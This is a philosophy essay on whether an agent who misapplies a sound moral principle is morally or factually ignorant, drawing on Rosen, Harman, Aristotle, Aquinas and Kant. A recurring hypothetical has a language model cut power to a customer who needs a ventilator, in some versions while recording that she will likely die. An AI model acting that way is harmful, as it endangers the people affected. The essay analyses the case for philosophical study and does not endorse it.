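# When an agent knows a moral principle but misapplies it: moral ignorance, factual ignorance or a failure of moral perception

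## Knowing a principle, knowing the facts, and the step between them

Moral ignorance means not knowing, or being wrong about, what is right, wrong or morally important. Factual ignorance concerns things that one can state without moral terms, such as what is in the sugar bowl, who owns a field or how long a battery lasts. The distinction matters for blame. Nearly everyone excuses a host who poisons a guest's tea because he innocently mistakes the poison for sugar, but philosophers disagree sharply about whether to excuse a host who knows it is poison and sincerely thinks it permissible to poison guests.

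Some mistakes don't fit well as either moral ignorance or factual ignorance. Someone can hold that seriously harming people is wrong, know every relevant fact about an act, and still not see that the act seriously harms anyone. Philosophers disagree about what she has got wrong. The disagreement matters because many of them think factual ignorance can excuse a wrongdoer but moral ignorance cannot.

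### Three steps

To judge that a particular act is wrong, an agent needs three things. The first is a moral principle, a general statement such as "seriously harming people is wrong". The second is a description of the case, covering who will do what and what will result. The third is a classifying judgement that the act, so described, is an instance of what the principle forbids. Suppose the description is that a supplier will open a switch and a machine in a customer's bedroom will stop. Harm is not part of that description, so the agent can't conclude from the principle that the act is wrong until she judges that stopping the machine is a way of seriously harming the customer.

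Mistakes of description are the easiest to illustrate. In a case from *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011), Anne's principles may be faultless, but she spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing it is sugar.

The standard example of a false principle is Gideon Rosen's slaveholder, an ordinary lord in the ancient Hittite kingdom. In the passage from Rosen's 2003 paper *Culpability and Ignorance*, quoted by Hartford (2019) in *Moral and Factual Ignorance*, the lord trades in human beings, makes them work without pay, splits up their families, and thinks himself entitled to do so. Rosen adds that the lord would have acted differently had he thought otherwise. The lord's belief doesn't rest on a factual mistake. As Harman describes the practice, the slaves were captives taken in battle, and nobody defended it by claiming that some group of people was inferior. In a later paper, *Ethics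 Is Hard*, Harman (2019) has the slaveholder concede that if he had been captured, his captors could permissibly have kept him as a slave. Rosen's 1999 notes, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, use a Sumerian lord for the same purpose, and in them he calls this ignorance "not of fact, but of principle".

Neither Anne nor the lord makes a mistake in classifying. The lord knows that he owns slaves. Compare Mr. Potter, a businessman whom FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, adapts from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. As Harman retells the case, Potter shuts down a business, and many people will lose their jobs as a result. He has thought about the morality of this and concluded that it is permissibly aggressive, when it is in fact reprehensibly ruthless. If Potter agrees that ruthlessness is wrong, as he very likely would, then he has the right principle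 and the right facts, and his only mistake is in the step between them. A misapplication is a wrong classifying judgement by an agent who accepts the principle and describes the case correctly.

### A disconnected ventilator

A hypothetical case can separate several of these errors. An electricity supplier has put a language model in charge of overdue accounts, with authority to cut off supply remotely. Whenever anyone asks, the model affirms that seriously harming people is wrong. It then disconnects a customer who needs a ventilator at home to breathe. The five versions of the case differ only in why the model disconnects her.

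- Version A: nothing in the customer's file mentions a ventilator.
- Version B: the file lists the ventilator and its six-hour battery. Restoring the supply takes a crew, and the schedule shows none free for two days. The model can repeat both numbers correctly. It never combines them.
- Version C: the model writes in its log that the customer will probably die. It does not count this as harming her. By its account the supplier is only ending a service.
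- Version D: the note about the ventilator is in the file, and the model has processed the file. It neither dismisses the note nor sets it against the debt. The note simply plays no part in the decision.
- Version E: the model expects the death, agrees that death is a serious harm, and denies that harm of this sort is wrong. The general affirmation has gone.

The puzzle concerns an agent with a sound principle and a correct description of the situation. Version A doesn't fit because the model lacks the one fact that matters, and Version E doesn't fit because the model's principle is unsound, which puts it with the case of the Hittite lord. Version C meets both conditions and is the purest of the five cases. The log already contains the worst fact about the disconnection, and no further report about batteries or crews would change the model's judgment.

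Version D also meets the conditions, though slightly less clearly. An agent can know something and fail to access it when acting. FitzPatrick discusses this possibility for knowledge of what one ought to do, and notes that it may sometimes be indeterminate whether the agent had the knowledge at that moment. There is less doubt here, because the decisive line was in the text the model processed. So the model has a correct description available but gives that line no weight.

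Versions C and D also differ in the kind of ignorance involved. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, distinguishes three ways of being ignorant of something: never having considered it, having considered it and come to a false belief, and having considered it without knowing what to believe. In version C the model falsely believes that it harms nobody. In version D it never considers the question of harm.

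Guerrero adds that an agent acts *from* ignorance, and not merely *in* it, only if she would have acted differently had she believed the truth. The ventilator case therefore also needs the stipulation that the model would have left this customer's supply on had it judged that disconnecting her was seriously harming her. Otherwise callousness might explain the act just as well, and the misclassification would make no difference to what the model did.

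Version B is the borderline case. Every entry in the model's description is true, and together the entries imply that the customer will go about forty-two hours without her machine, but the model has not drawn that inference. Its description is correct if a correct description needs only to contain the relevant records and no falsehoods, but not if it must also contain what plainly follows from those records. Either way, we can state what the model missed without moral vocabulary, because it missed a subtraction and its consequence for a machine.

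*Excusing Mistakes of Law* (Yaffe 2009) gives a close parallel from law. A traveller at an airport picks up the wrong bag, believing it is his because it looks exactly like his own. Strictly, his false belief is about a legal matter, because ownership depends on the law. Yet he need not be confused about property law; he is wrong about which bag this is. In version B, the model likewise makes a false classifying judgement, that the disconnection does no serious harm, because it leaves some arithmetic undone. Whether a false classifying judgement shows a misapplication therefore depends on how the judgement arose.

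### Where the usual definitions put the error

Versions C and D allow three answers. The first is that the model is morally ignorant, because it does not know that it is doing something morality forbids. The second is that it is factually ignorant, because it has the right principle and lacks only the knowledge that this particular act harms someone. This answer depends on the claim that truths about harm can be stated without moral terms. The third is that the model's moral perception has failed, meaning its capacity to notice, without being told, that a feature of a situation matters morally. On this answer, the model need not lack any knowledge.

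The definitions in common use leave little room for that choice. In the 2003 passage that Hartford quotes, Rosen's list of what a morally ignorant person may fail to know includes general moral rules, what one ought to do in a particular case, people's rights, one's own duties, and the fact that a certain act would be "cruel or abusive". The last item is a judgement about how to classify an act. Cruelty is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act. A person can know that cruelty is wrong, and know exactly what she is doing to the dog, without realising that it is cruel. Rosen's list makes her morally ignorant by definition.

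Rosen treats a related case the same way in his 1999 notes. He assumes for the sake of argument that Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, but had sound fundamental principles and reached his verdict after scrupulously reviewing the considerations on both sides. Although Truman's principles are nothing like the slaveholder's, Rosen classes both men as people who acted from moral ignorance and are not to blame for it. Truman probably erred in weighing rather than classifying, so his case does not exactly match version C, but it shows that Rosen's category extends well beyond false principles.

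Sliwa (2020), in *Excuse without Exculpation*, reaches a similar view. Sliwa argues that agents who know all the relevant non-moral facts may still fail to recognise a fact as morally relevant, misjudge its significance, weigh competing factors badly, or rely on a false principle. Moral ignorance is then any moral error that does not derive from ignorance about non-moral facts. Version D looks like a failure to recognise relevance, and version C like a misjudgement of significance. Even if the fit is inexact, the definition covers both, because it includes every moral error that non-moral ignorance does not explain. It also covers failures of moral perception and the case of the Hittite lord, and so rules out a third kind of moral error.

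Gimbel (2025) also distinguishes two kinds of moral mistake, errors of fact and errors of judgement. Gimbel admits that no absolute line separates them and counts cases involving thick concepts as errors of judgement. This is reasonable for the purpose of classification, but it does little to show whether those cases belong there.

Other definitions of moral ignorance are broader. *Ethics of ignorance* summarizes Wieland (2020) as defining it as ignorance about whether one's conduct is permissible. Read literally, that makes the model morally ignorant in all five versions, including version A, where nobody told it about the ventilator. Guerrero uses the term nearly as broadly. In one of his examples, a President knows the true moral theory, which in the story is that the right act is the one with the best consequences. She consults experts of every sort and signs a law, but she is wrong about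 its effects for reasons no one could have foreseen. Guerrero says that she acts from moral ignorance. By Sliwa's test her ignorance looks non-moral, since the unforeseen effects explain the whole error.

Wieland's wording and Guerrero's example classify ignorance by its content, so an agent who doesn't know that her act is wrong is morally ignorant. Sliwa classifies ignorance by its source. So does the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, which calls ignorance factual when an agent is unaware of doing wrong exclusively because she doesn't know some non-normative fact. The word "exclusively" keeps mixed ignorance, moral error that rests partly on false factual beliefs, out of the factual category. Classifying by source is more useful here because it separates the missing ventilator note in version A from the misread death in version C. It also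 puts versions C and D under moral ignorance without our having to decide whether the truth the model missed was a moral one.

### What hangs on the label

In Hartford's example, either kind of ignorance could lie behind the same act. Ned never tips while travelling in a country where waiters live on tips. In one version, he has never heard of the custom. In another, he knows about the custom and the waiters' wages but thinks it obviously fine, even shrewd, to keep his money. Elizabeth Harman, Nomy Arpaly, Maria Alvarez and Clayton Littlejohn defend the asymmetry thesis, the view that blameless factual ignorance excuses in a way that moral ignorance does not. On this view, the uninformed Ned may be excused, but the Ned who knows the facts is not. Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy are among the defenders of the parity thesis, the view that moral and factual ignorance excuse on the same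 terms.

Rosen argues for parity between factual and moral ignorance, starting with an ordinary trespasser. Ed walks across private land without knowing that it is private. Ed is to blame if he carelessly missed a well-marked boundary, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them. Rosen applies the same test to the slaveholder. He argues that in a society where nobody had made the case against slavery, only a moral genius would have seen that it was wrong, and people have no duty to be moral geniuses. For Rosen, the slaveholder isn't at fault just because any rational being could in principle discover moral truths, since the same is true of Fermat's Last Theorem and nobody faults Euler for not having proved it.

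Zimmerman's argument is more abstract. *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, by Alvarez and Littlejohn, sets it out step by step. Agnes does something wrong without believing it to be wrong. She is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for her ignorance. She is to blame only for what she controls, and nobody controls beliefs directly. So she is to blame only if she earlier controlled something that would have cured her ignorance. On this argument, blame always traces back to some occasion when the agent acted believing she was doing wrong, a position philosophers call volitionism.

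Alvarez and Littlejohn argue against the step from blame for the act to blame for the ignorance. It cannot rest on a general rule that people are to blame for what they do in a certain state only if they are to blame for being in that state, since Agnes can be to blame for what she does on Earth without being to blame for being there. And if one restricts the rule to states that responsibility requires, one assumes what Zimmerman has to prove, that responsibility requires a belief about right and wrong.

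They hold a quality-of-will view, on which blame depends on how much an agent cares about what matters morally. They describe an employer, Ayn, who knows how much she demands of her workers and what it does to them, but does not see that it is wrong. On their view, what matters is whether Ayn responds to the things that make her conduct wrong, and she need not think of it as wrong. They find it strange that an extortionist should be to blame if he regards extortion as immoral and blameless if he does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) similarly distinguishes awareness that an act is wrong from awareness of the features that make it wrong. In version C, the model does not believe that the disconnection is wrong, but it has written down the feature that makes it wrong. Alvarez and Littlejohn include agents who are ignorant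 of "the moral significance of the facts they have in view", a description that fits versions C and D.

Defenders of asymmetry can accept that some morally ignorant people are neither careless nor self-deceived. Arpaly, in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, grants that people can hold false moral beliefs as honestly as they make mistakes in calculus, but argues that even honestly held false moral beliefs do not excuse wrongdoing.

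Examples have not settled the matter. The two camps report opposite intuitions about cases that, as Sliwa points out, have the same structure. One camp relies on Rosen's slaveholder, and the other on Harman's Max, a Mafia man who sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people.

Whether version C counts as moral or factual ignorance therefore matters only if asymmetry is true. Both camps will ask much the same question about factual ignorance, whether some fault lies behind it, but only one camp will ask it about moral ignorance. Hartford doubts that the distinction should matter even to quality-of-will theorists. On their view, factual ignorance excuses because the wrong act then doesn't show a lack of concern, and Hartford argues that the same is sometimes true of moral ignorance. Hartford also finds a significant grey area between the two kinds of ignorance, and misapplying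 a principle may well fall within it.

Rosen excuses blameless ignorance of both kinds, so his broad definition of moral ignorance doesn't affect whom he excuses. He can classify "not knowing that an act would be cruel" as either moral or factual ignorance. But if a defender of asymmetry classifies it as moral, everyone who accepts the rule, has the facts, and fails only to connect them loses an excuse.

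## Aristotle's eater and Aquinas's mistaken conscience

Long before the asymmetry thesis, Aristotle held that people deserve pardon for some kinds of ignorance and blame for others. He also described someone who has a sound rule but goes wrong about the particular case. Together, the two passages support more than one reading of how he would judge a person who misapplies a principle.

### The step the eater misses

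In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how a person can judge rightly what to do and then do something else, a failing that translators call incontinence. Socrates had denied that this happens and held that people act against what is best only through ignorance. Aristotle answers that this view contradicts the observed facts, but he keeps the idea of ignorance and asks what kind it could be.

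His example concerns diet. A man knows that dry food is good for every man, that he is a man, and that "such and such food is dry". Whether the food in front of him is of that sort, he either doesn't know or doesn't use his knowledge. With barley bread standing in for Aristotle's "such and such", the reasoning he ought to complete is this:

1. Dry food is good for every man.
2. I am a man.
3. Barley bread is dry.
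4. This is barley bread.
5. So this food is good for me.

The man fails to see that this food is dry, but only because step 4 is missing. He has the rule and the general information about which foods are dry. Philosophers use the term "practical syllogism" for reasoning that runs from a general premise through a particular one to an action. *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?* notes that Aristotle treats it only in short passages of three works, although commentators have built a great deal on it.

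Aristotle distinguishes having knowledge from using it. Someone who is asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge only in a weak sense, and Aristotle thinks anger and sexual appetite put people in a similar condition. What people say in that condition is no evidence of what they know, since drunks recite verses of Empedocles and beginners in a science string its phrases together before they understand it. If the eater says that this food is dry and then ignores the fact, Aristotle would compare him to an actor speaking lines.

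His next example, about sweet things, comes closer to the misapplied principle. A man holds a general opinion that forbids him to taste something. He also thinks that everything sweet is pleasant and that this is sweet, and appetite leads him to taste it. He has perceived the relevant fact, since Aristotle remarks that "this is sweet" is the opinion at work in him, but he has connected it with pleasure and not with the prohibition. Similarly, the supplier's model in version C of the ventilator case records that the customer will probably die but treats this as a consequence of ending a service.

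It is uncertain how far the parallel holds. Aristotle never states the rule against tasting, so we can't tell whether sweetness is what makes it apply. Scholars also disagree about whether the incontinent man lacks the particular premise or only the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Aristotle's Ethics* calls Aristotle's remarks obscure and describes a reading on which the man's ignorance is only his failure to act as his premises require, with no separate cognitive error.

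In both of Aristotle's examples, appetite also causes the failure. The incontinent man recovers his knowledge the way a drunk man sobers up, and Aristotle leaves it to students of nature to explain how. In versions C and D, the error need not involve anything like appetite, and it would not pass with time.

### Which ignorance Aristotle pardons

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that ignorance of the universal is blameworthy, but that ignorance of the particulars, meaning the circumstances of the act and the things it affects, can make an act involuntary and so open to pardon and pity. He lists what a person may fail to know: who he is, what he is doing, whom or what he is acting on, with what instrument, to what end, and how, for instance gently or violently. Someone may mistake his son for an enemy, think that a sharp spear has a button on its point, or give a man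 a drink to save him and kill him with it.

Ignorance of a particular is not enough to make an act involuntary. The agent must also be pained by what he did and regret it; otherwise the act is merely "not voluntary". And he must act from ignorance and not merely in it, a distinction that Guerrero also relies on. A man in a drunken rage may not know what he is doing, but Aristotle attributes the act to the drink or the rage. In Book V he applies the same distinction to mistakes, excusing those made from ignorance but not those made in ignorance because of an unnatural or inhuman passion. This explains how he can blame the eater, who misses a particular step but does so because of his appetite.

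An agent could fail to judge that a particular act is a serious harm even when no appetite or rage explains the lapse.

The agent is arguably ignorant of a particular. The judgement is about one act, and Aristotle's list of particulars includes "what he is doing". Someone who doesn't realise that he is harming a person seems, in an ordinary sense, not to know what he is doing. Aristotle's example of Aeschylus also supports this reading. Aeschylus, accused over the religious mysteries, pleaded that he had not known something was a secret. A secret is something one may not tell, so the fact he missed already included a prohibition, and Aristotle counts his plea among the pardonable kinds.

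The opposing argument starts with the rest of the list. An onlooker could tell the agent almost every item without using a moral word: that is your son, the spear has no button, the cup will kill him. Even the secrecy of the mysteries could be a plain fact about what initiates had to keep to themselves, much as Yaffe's traveller is wrong about which bag is his, not about the law of property. The model in version C knows whom it is acting on, by what means and with what result. It fails only to see that the result counts against the act, and Aristotle says in the same passage that every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do and abstain from.

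Commentators in the Thomist tradition have taken that side. Caulfield (1951), in *Practical Ignorance in Moral Actions*, reads Book III as holding that a man acts voluntarily, and deserves blame, whether he doesn't know that fornication is evil or doesn't know that this particular act of fornication is evil. Only ignorance of circumstances makes the act involuntary. So a mistaken moral judgement about a single act can still be blameworthy, because "particular" refers to the circumstances of an act, not to every judgement about one.

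Spelling out the missing steps, on the model of the dry food, makes the difficulty clearer:

1. Seriously harming people is wrong.
2. Leaving a person without the means to breathe seriously harms her.
3. This disconnection will leave a person without the means to breathe.

In version A the model lacks step 3, which is a particular on any reading. In version C it has step 3 but lacks step 2, or does not use it. Step 2 is general, like "barley bread is dry". If Aristotle blames people for ignorance of any general truth, then the error in version C is blameworthy, but so is that of a man who doesn't know which foods are dry, and it is hard to believe Aristotle meant that. His example of the fatal drink is ambiguous here. The man who gave it may not have known what was in the cup, or he may have known what it was but not that it was poisonous. He seems to deserve pardon in either case.

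So Aristotle needs a narrower sense of "universal", restricted to general truths about right and wrong. Whether step 2 is such a truth depends on whether harm is a moral notion, and nothing in Book III settles that. Most of the examples support blaming the agent in version C, though Aeschylus's plea is the best evidence for pardon.

Some scholars doubt that Aristotle blames all ignorance of the universal. O'Hagan (2016), in *Moral Ignorance and Blameworthiness in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, names a dozen or so commentators, including Aquinas, who think he does. Several of them explain his severity by supposing that such ignorance always comes from negligence, but O'Hagan points out that Aristotle doesn't argue this in the chapter. James Urmson limits the doctrine to incontinence and extreme vice, such as thinking it good sport to harm others. O'Hagan objects that this leaves out people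 who are neither wicked nor acting against their better judgement, and those are the people who misapply a sound principle. O'Hagan himself holds that an act can be voluntary without deserving praise or blame, so Aristotle could excuse someone who grew up in a corrupt society with nobody to teach him better. Grgić (2026), in *Aristotle on when Ignorance is an Excuse*, also argues for relaxing the strict conditions, and holds that ignorance can excuse many acts that are not fully involuntary. If either is right, classing version C as ignorance of the universal no longer settles whether it deserves blame.

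### Conscience as a syllogism

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, defines conscience in *Question Seventeen* of his *De veritate* as the application of knowledge to a particular act. It is something a person does, not a faculty or a store of moral knowledge. He calls the store of first moral principles synderesis, which he holds never errs. Conscience can err because it has to apply those principles to particular acts.

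His own example goes like this:

1. I must do nothing that God's law forbids. (Synderesis supplies this.)
2. God's law forbids sex with this woman. (Higher reason, which concerns itself with divine law, supplies this.)
3. So I must abstain.

Aquinas allows two sources of error. Someone may draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, or reason from a false premise. Since synderesis is reliable, the false premise must be the one about the particular act. Aquinas mentions heretics who believe that God forbids oaths, and people who are mistaken about civil norms of justice.

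*On Conscience and Prudence* describes the usual form of the practical syllogism, in which a universal premise about something good or needed joins a premise about the particular. The second premise of Aquinas's example, about this woman, departs from the textbook form because it already classifies the act as forbidden by God's law. It leaves the facts of the case unstated, for instance that she is another man's wife.

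Aquinas also explains when conscience cannot go wrong. Nobody who accepts that every whole is greater than its part can doubt that *this* whole is greater than its part, because the linking premise is only that this whole is a whole. Similarly, he thinks, no conscience can judge that some evil should be done. So conscience can err only where the description of the act uses different words from the principle. An agent can be mistaken about whether the principle covers the disconnection if they describe it as ending a service, but not if they already describe it as a serious harm.

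The scheme creates a problem for anyone who wants to distinguish misapplying a principle from holding a false one. The heretics' belief about oaths is a general belief about what is wrong, but Aquinas treats it as an error below synderesis. By the same reasoning, the Hittite lord, who thinks himself entitled to own captives, could have an intact synderesis and err only in applying it. First principles as general as "do no evil" are safe from error because nearly all the substance of morality is in the more specific beliefs below them.

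### Two mistakes about another man's wife

Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae* 1-2, question 19, asks whether a mistaken conscience excuses, and contrasts two men. One believes he has a duty to sleep with another man's wife. The other sleeps with a woman who comes to him and whom he mistakes for his own wife. Each follows his conscience and would deny that God's law forbids his act.

Aquinas excuses only the man who is mistaken about who the woman is. His ignorance concerns a circumstance, and it makes the act involuntary if it doesn't come from negligence. The man who thinks adultery is a duty has no excuse, because he is ignorant of God's law, which he is obliged to know. Aquinas counts this ignorance as voluntary even if the man never chose it, because he neglected to learn what he should have.

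Aquinas also holds that a mistaken conscience binds. If that man acts against what he sincerely takes to be God's command, he wills something as bad, and so sins. He therefore does wrong whether he obeys his conscience or defies it. Aquinas denies that he is trapped, because he can give up the error.

Neither man misapplies a principle in the sense at issue here. A third man would, if he accepted that adultery is forbidden and knew that the woman had a husband, but thought that sleeping with her wasn't adultery because the husband had been abroad for ten years. He knows all the relevant circumstances, so Aquinas's test doesn't excuse him, presumably because knowing the law includes knowing roughly what it covers. The test would give the same result for Version C.

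But Aquinas doesn't say in this article how far into particular cases the duty to know the law extends. It's plausible that everyone must know that a long absence doesn't dissolve a marriage, but much less plausible that everyone must know how the law applies to every complicated case. Aquinas says in *De veritate* that conscience can err because it deals with particulars. One could accept his whole framework and still excuse a misapplication that careful people would make.

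Caulfield uses Aquinas to explain how such errors happen, in a way that makes them harder to excuse. Human reason considers the aspects of a thing one at a time, and even the worst thing has some attractive aspect. If that aspect pleases the will, the will keeps reason's attention on it, and reason then judges the act good without qualification. Caulfield concludes that this ignorance results from sin rather than causing it. The account fits a person who dwells on the money and never lets himself think about the victim. It doesn't obviously fit an agent who would have stopped at once had it recognised the harm, since such an agent has no evident attraction to what it overlooks. The ventilator case needed to stipulate an agent of this kind.

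### Kant's rule for applying rules

Aristotle and Aquinas locate the error in a premise that the agent lacks, doesn't use or gets wrong. Kant argues in *Critique of Pure Reason* that supplying a premise can't always cure the error, because applying a rule takes judgement, which he defines as the capacity to settle whether something falls under a given rule. If we add a second rule for applying the first, someone has to judge whether the case falls under the second rule, and the same is true of any further rule. Judgement therefore can't come from rules alone. Kant calls it a special talent that people can practise but nobody can teach, and identifies it with mother-wit.

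Kant says that a physician, judge or statesman may know many excellent rules, and even teach them well, and still misapply them. He thinks such a person may lack the natural power of judgement, and so understand the universal in the abstract but be unable to tell whether a concrete case falls under it. Or the person may have had too little training through examples and practice. Kant values examples because they sharpen judgement, but he warns that they seldom fit a rule exactly and can encourage people to use rules as mere rules of thumb.

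The regress argument shows that any body of instructions, however long, needs an agent who can apply some instruction without consulting another. But even if no single rule could prevent every misapplication, each misapplication might have been prevented by some rule. The agent in version C has already concluded that this disconnection would leave someone without the means to breathe, so if it had been told that doing this is a serious harm, it would have had no further question to answer. Its failure may therefore have been the lack of a general truth, as the comparison with dry food suggested.

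The regress argument also applies to judgments that have nothing to do with morality, such as whether this is barley bread, whether this rash is measles, or whether this plate is round. If it establishes a capacity, it is the one used in all of these judgments, so a modern theorist who wants a distinctively moral perception needs a further argument. The regress also doesn't show that this capacity is a single thing, since a person may be excellent at diagnosing rashes but hopeless at noticing cruelty.

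The argument doesn't support even the word "talent". A coin-sorting machine drops each coin through the slot that fits it. It consults no rule, so no regress begins, yet nobody would credit it with mother-wit. Some disposition to respond correctly to cases stops the regress, but the argument doesn't show whether that disposition is inborn, comes from training or is a mechanism that an engineer could describe completely.

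Kant's physician raises a harder problem, which is whether an agent who misapplies a principle knows it at all. Kant assumes that the physician understands his rules and lacks only the power to apply them. Aristotle's example of the drunk reciting Empedocles suggests a less generous description. One might say that someone who can't recognise plain instances of harm doesn't fully understand "seriously harming people is wrong", however fluently he repeats it. On that view, a gross enough misapplication is evidence that the agent never had the principle. Kant's description is more convincing when the agent applies the rule correctly in most cases and fails in a few. A physician who diagnoses measles correctly in ninety-nine patients and misses it in the hundredth surely knows what measles is.

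## An engineer and a harasser who both know the facts

A physician can see every sign of measles and still not think of measles. *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (Harman 2017) describes an engineer in a similar position. The case is a problem for the asymmetry thesis, which Harman defends. Its defenders say a slaveholder deserves blame because he knows what he is doing, whatever he thinks about its morality. The engineer also knows what she is doing, in much the same sense, but nobody would blame her.

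### Emily, Sam and Harry

An earthquake has destroyed part of a building, and ten people are trapped inside. Emily is the engineer in charge of getting them out. Her assistants have used infrared scans to build a computer model that shows exactly where every person and every piece of wall is, and she knows the physical laws that determine what will happen wherever her crew digs. She soon sees that Plan A, removing the whole of one wall, would save nine people and leave one to die. Plan B, removing a particular part of a different wall, would save all ten. Emily knows everything she needs to discover Plan B, but the reasoning is tricky. She thinks carefully until any further delay would suffocate everyone, and then goes ahead with Plan A.

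Harman judges Emily's act wrong, because it lets someone die whom she could have saved, but judges Emily plainly blameless. *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (Harman 2019) distinguishes objectively wrong acts from subjectively wrong ones, which are wrong given what the agent has to go on. For example, a doctor named Evan knows that medicine A will cure his patient with an unpleasant side effect. He also knows that one of B and C will cure the patient with no side effect and that the other will kill him, but not which is which. Evan should prescribe A, though he knows that a better medicine is available. Emily's choice, like Evan's, is wrong only in the objective sense, because she chose the best plan she had found. Objective wrongness is enough to raise the puzzle of why she has an excuse.

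In Harman's example, Harry makes repeated romantic and sexual advances to Tess, who works under him and has refused him every time. He knows all the non-moral facts that make this sexual harassment, but he doesn't know that it is sexual harassment or that it is wrong. In one version, he lives before the idea of sexual harassment became widely known. In the other, he knows the term but thinks it applies only when a boss explicitly offers a subordinate a deal in return for sex. Harman sees no reason to think Harry blameless in either version.

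Sam keeps slaves, knows every relevant non-moral fact and believes that slaveholding is permissible. Harman blames him as well.

Sam, like the Hittite lord, accepts a false principle. The Harry with the narrow definition comes much closer to misapplying a sound one. He presumably agrees that sexual harassment is wrong, and he describes his conduct correctly, but he wrongly thinks the principle doesn't cover it. Emily is similar. She accepts that it is wrong to let people die unnecessarily, and she describes the building correctly, but she fails to see that her principle forbids Plan A. If misapplication is a single kind of error, she and Harry have both made it.

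### Four conditions for blame

Harman looks for a condition that Sam and Harry meet and Emily does not, and labels the four candidates with one to four asterisks. Descriptive names are easier to follow.

| Condition | What it requires | Sam | Harry | Emily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (\*) | The agent knows that the act has some feature, and that feature is enough to make an act wrong | Meets it | Probably meets it | Meets it |
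| Sole maker (\*\*) | The agent knows that the act has some feature, and that feature is *what makes* the act wrong | Meets it | Fails it | Fails it |
| Wrong-maker (\*\*\*) | The agent knows that the act has some feature, and that feature *makes* the act wrong, perhaps along with others | Meets it | Meets it | Seems to meet it |
| Concern (\*\*\*\*) | As for wrong-maker, and the agent goes ahead because of caring too little about avoiding acts with that feature | Meets it | Meets it | Disputed |

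The sufficiency condition seems to explain Sam's guilt. He knows that he is holding slaves, and holding slaves is enough to make his conduct wrong. Unfortunately, the condition also applies to Emily. If asked for everything pertinent she knew about the rescue, she would give the positions of the people and the walls, state the physical laws, and add that she was about to remove this wall. Together, these facts describe one long, complicated feature of her act, which Harman calls feature α. Any act with feature α lets someone die unnecessarily, because the layout and the laws guarantee that Plan B would have worked. So Emily knows that her act has a feature that is enough to make it wrong. She hasn't worked out what that feature guarantees, much as someone can know that a box holds 17 rows of 23 marbles without knowing that it holds 391.

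Harman mentions another flaw in a note. If Joe punches Kyle, the fact that Joe is hurting him can make the punch wrong, even though boxers hurt each other permissibly. If only sufficient features counted, the punch would be wrong because of a very long fact, which includes the absence of a boxing match, of any need for self-defence and of any tragedy that the punch averts. It is more natural to say that the pain makes the punch wrong, given that nothing justifies it.

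The sole maker condition starts from how people would answer the question "What makes Emily's act wrong?" They would say that it lets a person die unnecessarily, and wouldn't mention the positions of the walls. Emily doesn't know that anyone is dying unnecessarily, so she doesn't know of the feature that makes her act wrong. The condition therefore distinguishes her from Sam, who knows that he is a slaveholder.

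It then excuses Harry. People would say his conduct is wrong because it is sexual harassment, and he doesn't know that it is. He knows only that he keeps making advances to a subordinate who has refused each one, which Harman calls feature β. If harassment is the one thing that makes his conduct wrong, then Harry is as ignorant of it as Emily is of the unnecessary death.

Harman thinks the trouble comes from the words "what makes it wrong", which suggest that only one thing makes an act wrong. If more than one thing can, Harry's conduct can be wrong both because it is harassment and because he is pressing a subordinate who keeps saying no. The wrong-maker condition allows this, so it applies to Harry and he is blameworthy again. But it seems to apply to Emily for the same reason, which would make her blameworthy again too. Her act is wrong because it lets someone die unnecessarily, and there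 is no obvious reason to deny that feature α also makes it wrong.

The concern condition helps explain why knowledge matters to blame. Someone who knows that an act has a bad feature and does it anyway probably doesn't care enough about avoiding that feature. Harman means care for things that matter morally, such as not hurting people and keeping promises, rather than a general wish to be moral. Knowledge isn't an infallible sign of how much a person cares. Severe depression can stop someone from acting on what she cares about and so reduce her blame, and a person whose brain is controlled by a neurosurgeon through an implanted device wouldn't be to blame at all. Sam and Harry have no such excuse. Sam doesn't care at all about avoiding slaveholding, and Harry doesn't care about avoiding repeated advances to a woman who has turned him down.

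Emily obviously cares about the people in the building. But the condition concerns her attitude to acts with feature α, and she performs one deliberately and without any reluctance, knowing that it has the feature. To show that she doesn't meet the condition, we need to show either that feature α doesn't make her act wrong, or that her willingness to perform an act with that feature doesn't come from too little care.

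### Two ways to clear Emily

In a 2016 Princeton dissertation that Harman discusses, Arlyss Gease holds that the unnecessary death is a moral reason against Plan A, and that the arrangement of the walls and people is only evidence that there is such a reason. This view would support the claim that feature α doesn't make Emily's act wrong.

Harman objects that "making" is transitive. Feature α makes it the case that someone dies unnecessarily, and the unnecessary death makes the act wrong, so feature α makes the act wrong. To reject this, one would have to say that a fact can be no reason at all even though it makes true another fact that is a moral reason. Harman is not convinced that this is possible. The word "evidence" also fits badly. A blood test is evidence of an infection but doesn't produce it, whereas the arrangement of the walls is part of what makes the tenth death unnecessary.

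Gease's view has a further problem with Harry. If the wall positions are mere evidence of an unnecessary death, someone could say that Tess's refusals are mere evidence of harassment, and then Harry wouldn't know of any moral reason against his conduct either. A good answer is that "She has already said no four times" is a complete reason to stop, which a person can act on without asking whether the conduct counts as harassment, while "That beam is two metres from the stairwell" is no reason to do anything until someone adds what follows for the people inside. One can accept Harman's point about chains and still hold that a caring person responds directly to only some of the facts in a chain. This keeps the difference Gease wanted, but it needs an account of which facts those are.

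The other way to excuse Emily is to say that she doesn't fully understand feature α. If she doesn't grasp what she is willing to do, her willingness doesn't show that she cares too little. The obvious reason to think she lacks this understanding is that she doesn't see what the feature implies. Harman replies that Harry doesn't see that feature β implies he is harassing Tess. A defender of this solution would have to explain why missing an implication shows a lack of understanding in Emily but not in Harry, and Harman doubts that anyone can do so without excusing Harry too.

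It is also strange to say that Emily doesn't understand the facts, since she can give the position of every wall and explain the laws that apply to them. A chess player can understand a position well and still miss a forced win in it. If understanding a fact required seeing everything that follows from it, nobody would understand very much.

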